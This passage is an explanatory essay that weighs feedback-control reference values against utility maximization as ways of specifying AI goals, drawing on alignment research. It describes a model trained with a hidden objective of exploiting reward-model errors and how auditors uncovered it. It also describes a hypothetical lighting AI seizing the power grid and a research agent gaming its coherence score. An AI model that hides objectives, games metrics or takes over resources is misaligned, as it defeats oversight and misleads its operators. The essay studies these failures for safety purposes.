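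The model also began to exploit errors it had read about but hadn't been trained to exploit. A collection of separate habits wouldn't have spread this way, so the simplest explanation is that the model had learned to do whatever it expected reward models to score highly, which is a goal in something like the economist's sense. Researchers could test this further by giving the model convincing evidence that reward models now penalize chocolate. It should then leave chocolate out if it has that goal, but keep adding it if it only has a habit.

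Four teams who didn't know about the objective then investigated the model, and three of them identified it. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, and the fourth did not. The successful teams questioned the model in ways designed to expose the objective, searched its training data and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into features that people can often interpret.

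The result is encouraging, but the teams inferred the model's objective by combining clues, not by locating a utility function inside it. Some of the best clues were in the training documents, and a model that picked up an unintended goal from ordinary training might have no documents that spell the goal out. The organizers also knew the objective, so they could check the teams' answers. In a real audit, nobody could tell a team that it had found the wrong objective or missed a second one.

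### Structures found so far

The clearest discoveries are a signal for a target's position in a network that processes images of mazes, and plans that guide later moves in a network with memory that plays Sokoban. For agents that follow long and varied instructions, a proof establishes that their behaviour contains a model of the environment, but it doesn't depend on locating that model in a particular part of the network. Auditors can sometimes describe in words an objective that was trained into a language model. None of these studies isolated a score that ranks outcomes, or a reference value together with the comparison that uses it.

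The missing reference value is partly due to the choice of tasks. A maze run ends when the agent reaches the cheese, and a Sokoban level ends when the last box is in place. Neither agent has to hold anything steady, so training put little pressure on either to develop the components of a feedback controller.

The simulated car from the disturbance tests, which stays 40 metres behind another car, would be a better subject. An investigator could look for an internal signal that is zero at 40 metres, positive when the gap is larger and negative when it is smaller. She could then add a constant to that signal, without having to find the number 40 anywhere in the network. If the signal is the error in a feedback loop, the agent should settle at a new distance and maintain it when the other car changes speed.

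## Specifying a goal: a level to hold or a quantity to maximize

Shifting the car's error signal changes a goal that training produced, but the agent's designer has to choose a goal in the first place. She could tell the agent to stay two seconds behind the car ahead, which gives it a reference value, or to travel as far as it can without crashing, which gives it a quantity to maximize. Some writers on AI safety think reference values are generally safer, because an agent with a level to hold has a reason to stop once it reaches that level.

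### Umbrellas or the sun

The blogger Vaniver, who has written about control theory for people interested in AI, recalls a conversation about an AI in charge of street lighting. The other person suggested that the AI might destroy the sun to keep the street from getting too bright. Vaniver thought it might buy some umbrellas, a more proportionate response.

A controller's effort shrinks along with the error. Suppose a controller has to keep a street at 10 lux, roughly the level of a residential street at night. If dusk provides 6 lux, the lamps need to add only 4. An AI told to make the street as bright as possible would run every lamp at full power and try to add more lamps.

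However, the midday sun provides about 100,000 lux. The error at noon is about 25,000 times as large as at dusk, so a proportional controller would respond 25,000 times as strongly in the other direction. An ordinary street light does no harm at noon because it can only switch off. The rule determines how strongly the AI responds but not what means it uses. An AI that is free to choose its means will prefer umbrellas only if something makes it favour means that take less effort. A penalty on effort in a utility function would have the same effect.

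The argument also relies on an agent being able to hold many reference values at once. Someone who agrees to fix the street lighting will usually also stay within the budget and let the neighbours sleep, although nobody mentioned either. On Powers's theory, she has a reference value for each, and these stay in force while she works on the lights. A planner that maximizes a single score will sacrifice anything the score leaves out to raise it slightly.

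A feedback controller should avoid the side effects of maximizing one score if its effort shrinks with its error and its many reference values protect what the instruction leaves out. Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, makes a similar case from biology. An animal can eat too much as well as too little, and extra food doesn't make up for a lack of water. Pihlakas argues that an agent has less to gain from extreme actions when its goals have an upper limit.

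But a designer has to write the list of reference values, and a list that leaves out the sun doesn't protect it. A utility function can contain the same list, with a penalty for departing from each level. The argument therefore mostly supports giving an agent goals it can fully achieve, whether they are written as reference values or as a utility function.

### Problems that a level doesn't solve

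An agent that looks ahead may go to extremes to make sure it holds its level. Suppose the lighting AI gets a utility of 1 if the street stays at 10 lux every night this year and 0 otherwise. With a spare generator, it has a 99.9 percent chance of success, and taking over the regional power grid would raise that to 99.99 percent. If its utility function doesn't penalize the takeover, it will take over the grid. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has a similar example, in which an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips keeps recounting them because it can never be certain it has succeeded.

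A thermostat would never do this, because it reacts only to the current error. But the animals that learned to warm up before their daily dose of ethanol kept their temperature steadier than a thermostat could have. A designer who adds this kind of foresight to get better control gives up much of what makes a thermostat safe.

Reference values also don't determine how to choose between gambles. The researcher Kaj Sotala asked Vaniver how a controller would choose between two plans that might each create some lives and end others. Vaniver answered that an engineer could build a controller that compares probability distributions, but that it would need a function to rank them, which would be a utility function.

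A reference value alone doesn't determine which plan an AI will choose when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the reference value for the street lighting is 10 lux. One plan gives 8 lux for certain, while another gives 10 lux with a probability of 80 percent and total darkness otherwise. If the AI minimizes the average size of the error, the plans tie at 2 lux each. If it minimizes the average squared error, it prefers the certain plan, which has an average of 4 compared with 20 for the gamble. If it maximizes the probability of getting exactly 10 lux, it prefers the gamble.

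An agent can also hold the wrong variable perfectly. If the reference value applies to a light sensor's reading, a small bulb next to the sensor will keep the reading at 10 lux while the street stays dark. Maximizers have the same weakness. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI research agent that was supposed to improve a system for sorting items into nested groups. The agent found that it could raise the coherence score just by making more and smaller groups, until many contained a single item.

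The researchers limited the number of levels in the hierarchy and added another measure of quality. The system now had to meet three criteria, but in 15 runs with more than 150 rounds of changes, it never met all three at once. They concluded that the criteria conflicted and that more tuning wouldn't have helped.

Reference values conflict in the same way when an agent has too few means of meeting them. Suppose the street has 4 lux without lamps, and each lux the lamps add there also adds half a lux to the bedroom windows. One controller has a reference value of 10 lux for the street, another has a reference value of zero for the windows, and both act on the same lamps with a gain of 9. They settle at 7.7 lux on the street and 1.9 on the windows, so neither reference value is met. Hoods that direct the light downward would let the AI meet both. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo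 and colleagues, 2026) includes insufficient capacity and misaligned subgoals among the main ways of losing control, along with faulty sensing and the inability to change a goal.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) proposes two layers of feedback for AI agents. An inner loop keeps the agent's work close to its objectives, and an outer loop revises the objectives when the inner loop's corrections keep failing. The outer loop, which the proposal calls an open engineering problem, might have detected that the three criteria were incompatible. But revising them would require knowing which one mattered most, and three target levels don't contain that information. An agent that lowers its targets whenever they prove difficult could also meet them without improving its work.

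Developers of language models face a conflict of this kind between helpfulness and safety. According to *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), aggressive safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests, while training for helpfulness can make it less safe. The paper recommends measuring the two separately and looking for compromises in which neither can improve without making the other worse. There are usually many such compromises, so someone still has to choose one.

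### Agents with levels to hold

Pihlakas tested how well agents trained by reinforcement learning hold levels in a small grid world with food, water and other objects. The agents used one of three standard learning methods (DQN, PPO or A2C), each with three network designs. Pihlakas trained each combination 100 times, for about a million steps, and then tested it on new layouts. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, had only one trial per task. The table gives average scores, and the column for trained agents shows the best of the nine combinations.

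| Task | Random moves | Best trained agents | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect as much food as possible | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Keep food level in range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and water levels in range | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

The best agents were almost perfect at collecting food without limit, but no better than chance at eating the right amount. When the layout never changed, the best score for keeping one level in range rose to −72.91, which is still poor. The handwritten rules show that the task isn't hard for a designer who can program the behaviour directly.

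The scores combine penalties for too much and too little, so we can't conclude from them that these agents ate too much. GPT-4o mini's score with two needs is exactly double its score with one, and the same is true of some A2C agents in the fixed layout. An agent that never ate or drank would produce this pattern, while one that overate would be less likely to, because it can't stand on the food and the water at the same time. Some of these agents may therefore have failed to learn anything useful, rather than learned to maximize the wrong quantity.

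*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the map and tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, another small model from 2024, with numbers alone. At each step, the model received its current level and the reward for its last action, and replied with how much to consume. Random changes also pushed the level up or down. The model could not lower a level itself, so it had to wait whenever the level was too high. Each model did 10 runs of 100 steps on each task and could see the full history of its current run.

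Both models did well when they had one level to hold but had serious trouble with two, even though the levels didn't affect each other. In many runs, they behaved sensibly for dozens of steps and then began to consume far too much for one of the levels. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta note in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that the models usually didn't recover.

They found the failures by reading the logs and don't give failure rates. They argue that averages would be misleading, because the failures start at different times and affect different levels in different runs. That is a good reason not to average the levels, but they could still have counted the runs in which either level ran away.

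In the most extreme run that Pihlakas and Kuriakose present, GPT-4o mini had a target of 100 for each level, and the second level finished almost 11,000 above its target. From step 31 onward, each time the model consumed anything for the second level, it consumed about 5 units more than the previous time, reaching 325 units in step 99. In the steps they print, however, the first level was never more than 10 from its target.

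For 22 of those steps, starting with step 8, when the problem began, the log also records the levels just before the model acted. In seven of them, the first level was below target, and the model topped it up and consumed nothing for the second. In the other 15, it consumed only for the second. By the test for the controlled variable, the model was still controlling its first level. It apparently went wrong when the first level needed no topping up, because it then consumed for the second level instead of waiting.

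Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare such failures to the behavior of a runaway optimizer, but the model was maximizing only in the weak sense. The rewards penalized excess, so a competent maximizer wouldn't have behaved this way.

A simpler explanation is that the model was continuing a pattern. In another task, the models divided up to 10 units per step between two goods, each of which became less rewarding as they collected more of it. In one run, GPT-4o mini started with 5 units of each. Although it was told that balance was beneficial, it then shifted one unit at a time from the first good to the second until it chose 0 and 10, which it was still choosing at the end of the run. A 2026 revision of *BioBlue* proposes that models increasingly base their actions on their own recent actions instead of the instructions, but leaves open why this happens only with more than one objective.

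These results are only weak evidence against using reference values to specify goals. The models were instructed to "optimise for the best rewards", which presented the levels as part of something to maximize. A better test would ask a model to keep both numbers near 100, without mentioning rewards. Pihlakas and Kuriakose list removing the rewards as an open question. The leading models of late 2026 are also far more capable than the two they tested. But the results do show that a brief test isn't enough, because in one run GPT-4o mini managed both levels properly for 41 steps before it went wrong.

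Agents without a numerical target can also fail to stop. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that keep researching a topic after they have found what they need. In teams of agents, one that checks answers may keep rejecting correct ones. In both cases, a temporary subgoal has replaced the main goal, and no level of the subgoal counts as enough.

### Stopping short of the maximum

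A designer can also keep a utility function but change how the agent uses it. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) starts with a set of actions and the probability that a trusted source, such as a human engineer, would take each one. A quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones until their probabilities add up to q. It then picks one at random, weighted by the original probabilities.

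Suppose an engineer asked to improve the street lighting would replace the lamps 90 percent of the time, add hoods 9 percent of the time, put up a canopy almost 1 percent of the time, and propose destroying the sun one time in a million. Destroying the sun gets the highest score, followed by the canopy, the hoods and the lamps.

| Rule | Lamps | Hoods | Canopy | Destroy the sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
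| Imitate the engineer | 90% | 9% | about 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | never | 90% | about 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1% | never | never | almost always | 1 in 10,000 |
| Maximizer | never | never | never | always |

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the engineer. The expected amount of any harm is therefore at most 1/q times what the engineer would cause, even if the designer didn't foresee the harm. Specifying a reference value or an ordinary utility function doesn't provide this bound.

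The guarantee depends on the engineer being safe, and it weakens over a series of decisions. If a disaster requires three separate choices and the agent quantilizes each one with q at 1 percent, the disaster could become a million times as likely. A quantilizer is also little use for tasks that few engineers would know how to do, because the best 1 percent of the engineer's ideas would still be bad.

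Aspiration-based agents, developed by Jobst Heitzig and colleagues, aim for a given expected result instead of the highest one. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and Oliver describe an agent that tracks one or more quantities and has an aspiration, which is a range of acceptable expected totals. Before each action, the agent works out which totals it could still achieve afterwards. It chooses actions, at random if necessary, so that the expected total stays within the aspiration, and then sets a new aspiration for the next situation.

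For example, the lighting AI might aspire to 100 hours of good lighting this month. Depending on its later choices, repairing the old lamps could give an expected total of 0 to 80 hours, and installing new ones 60 to 300. It could install new lamps and then aim for 100 hours. It could also toss a coin to decide whether to repair the old lamps and aim for 80 hours or install new ones and aim for 120. Both plans give an expected total of 100 hours, so the designer can add a rule for choosing the safer one. Such a rule could affect a maximizer's choice only if several plans tied for the highest score.

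Dima and colleagues prove that their agent meets any aspiration that is feasible at the start, if it knows the relevant probabilities and its environment is finite and never returns to an earlier state. An AI that aspired to a 99.9 percent chance of keeping the street at 10 lux would not need to take over the power grid. But the guarantee covers only the expected result. A plan with an equal chance of 0 or 200 hours of good lighting also has an expected total of 100 hours, so the designer needs the additional rule to exclude such gambles.

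### Goals in words

Companies that build language models also describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language. OpenAI does so in its public Model Spec, which it reorganized in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes faithfulness as the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. OpenAI also removed much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations that instructions don't cover.

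The firm boundaries work like limits on what a maximizer may do, but the values have neither reference levels nor numerical weights. A model that follows the Model Spec has to work out what an instruction leaves unsaid. If someone asks it to make the street as bright as possible, it should realize that the neighbours want to sleep, even though nobody has given it a reference value for bedroom windows. This avoids the need for a complete list, but the model has to infer people's goals correctly, and it faces all the difficulties that human observers do.

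It is also harder to check whether a model has met such a goal, because there is no agreed way to measure how far a model is from "care", as there is for how far a street's lighting is from 10 lux. Evaluators can test individual cases and argue about the results. Developers who train a model on scores for following such values also face the earlier problem that the scores may leave out something the words were meant to include.

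### Choosing a form for the goal

A reference value suits a quantity that can be too high or too low, if the agent can sense it directly and has enough control over it. Examples include room temperature, a car's following distance and the amount of stock in a warehouse. The amount of evidence an AI agent gathers in its research might also qualify, if its instructions specify how much is enough.

For things that people want more of without limit, such as income, Pihlakas recommends a utility function with diminishing returns. Suppose an agent can divide 10 units between two goods, and a unit of the first is worth 10 percent more. If the agent adds up the values, it will put all 10 units into the first good. If the value of x units is proportional to ln(1 + x) instead, it will put 5.3 units into the first and 4.7 into the second. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that training on simple sums may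 be one reason why language models neglect some of their objectives, but they haven't tested this.

Safety limits need different treatment, because no amount of income should make up for a serious injury. Pihlakas discusses a proposal to satisfy such limits up to a threshold before maximizing anything else, and suggests that penalties for breaking most of them should grow steeply with the size of the violation. Utility functions are still the natural choice for rare decisions with uncertain results, such as whether to build a new power station. In these cases there may be nothing to hold steady and no chance to correct an error.

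Many tasks involve several kinds of goal. A town council might weigh accidents, electricity bills and lost sleep to choose a level of 10 lux for its streets, then leave controllers to adjust the lamps every night to hold that level. The controllers don't need to evaluate gambles to do this. The designer of the car-following agent could divide the work in the same way, with a utility function for choosing a route and deciding when to overtake, and a reference value of two seconds for the gap behind the car in front.
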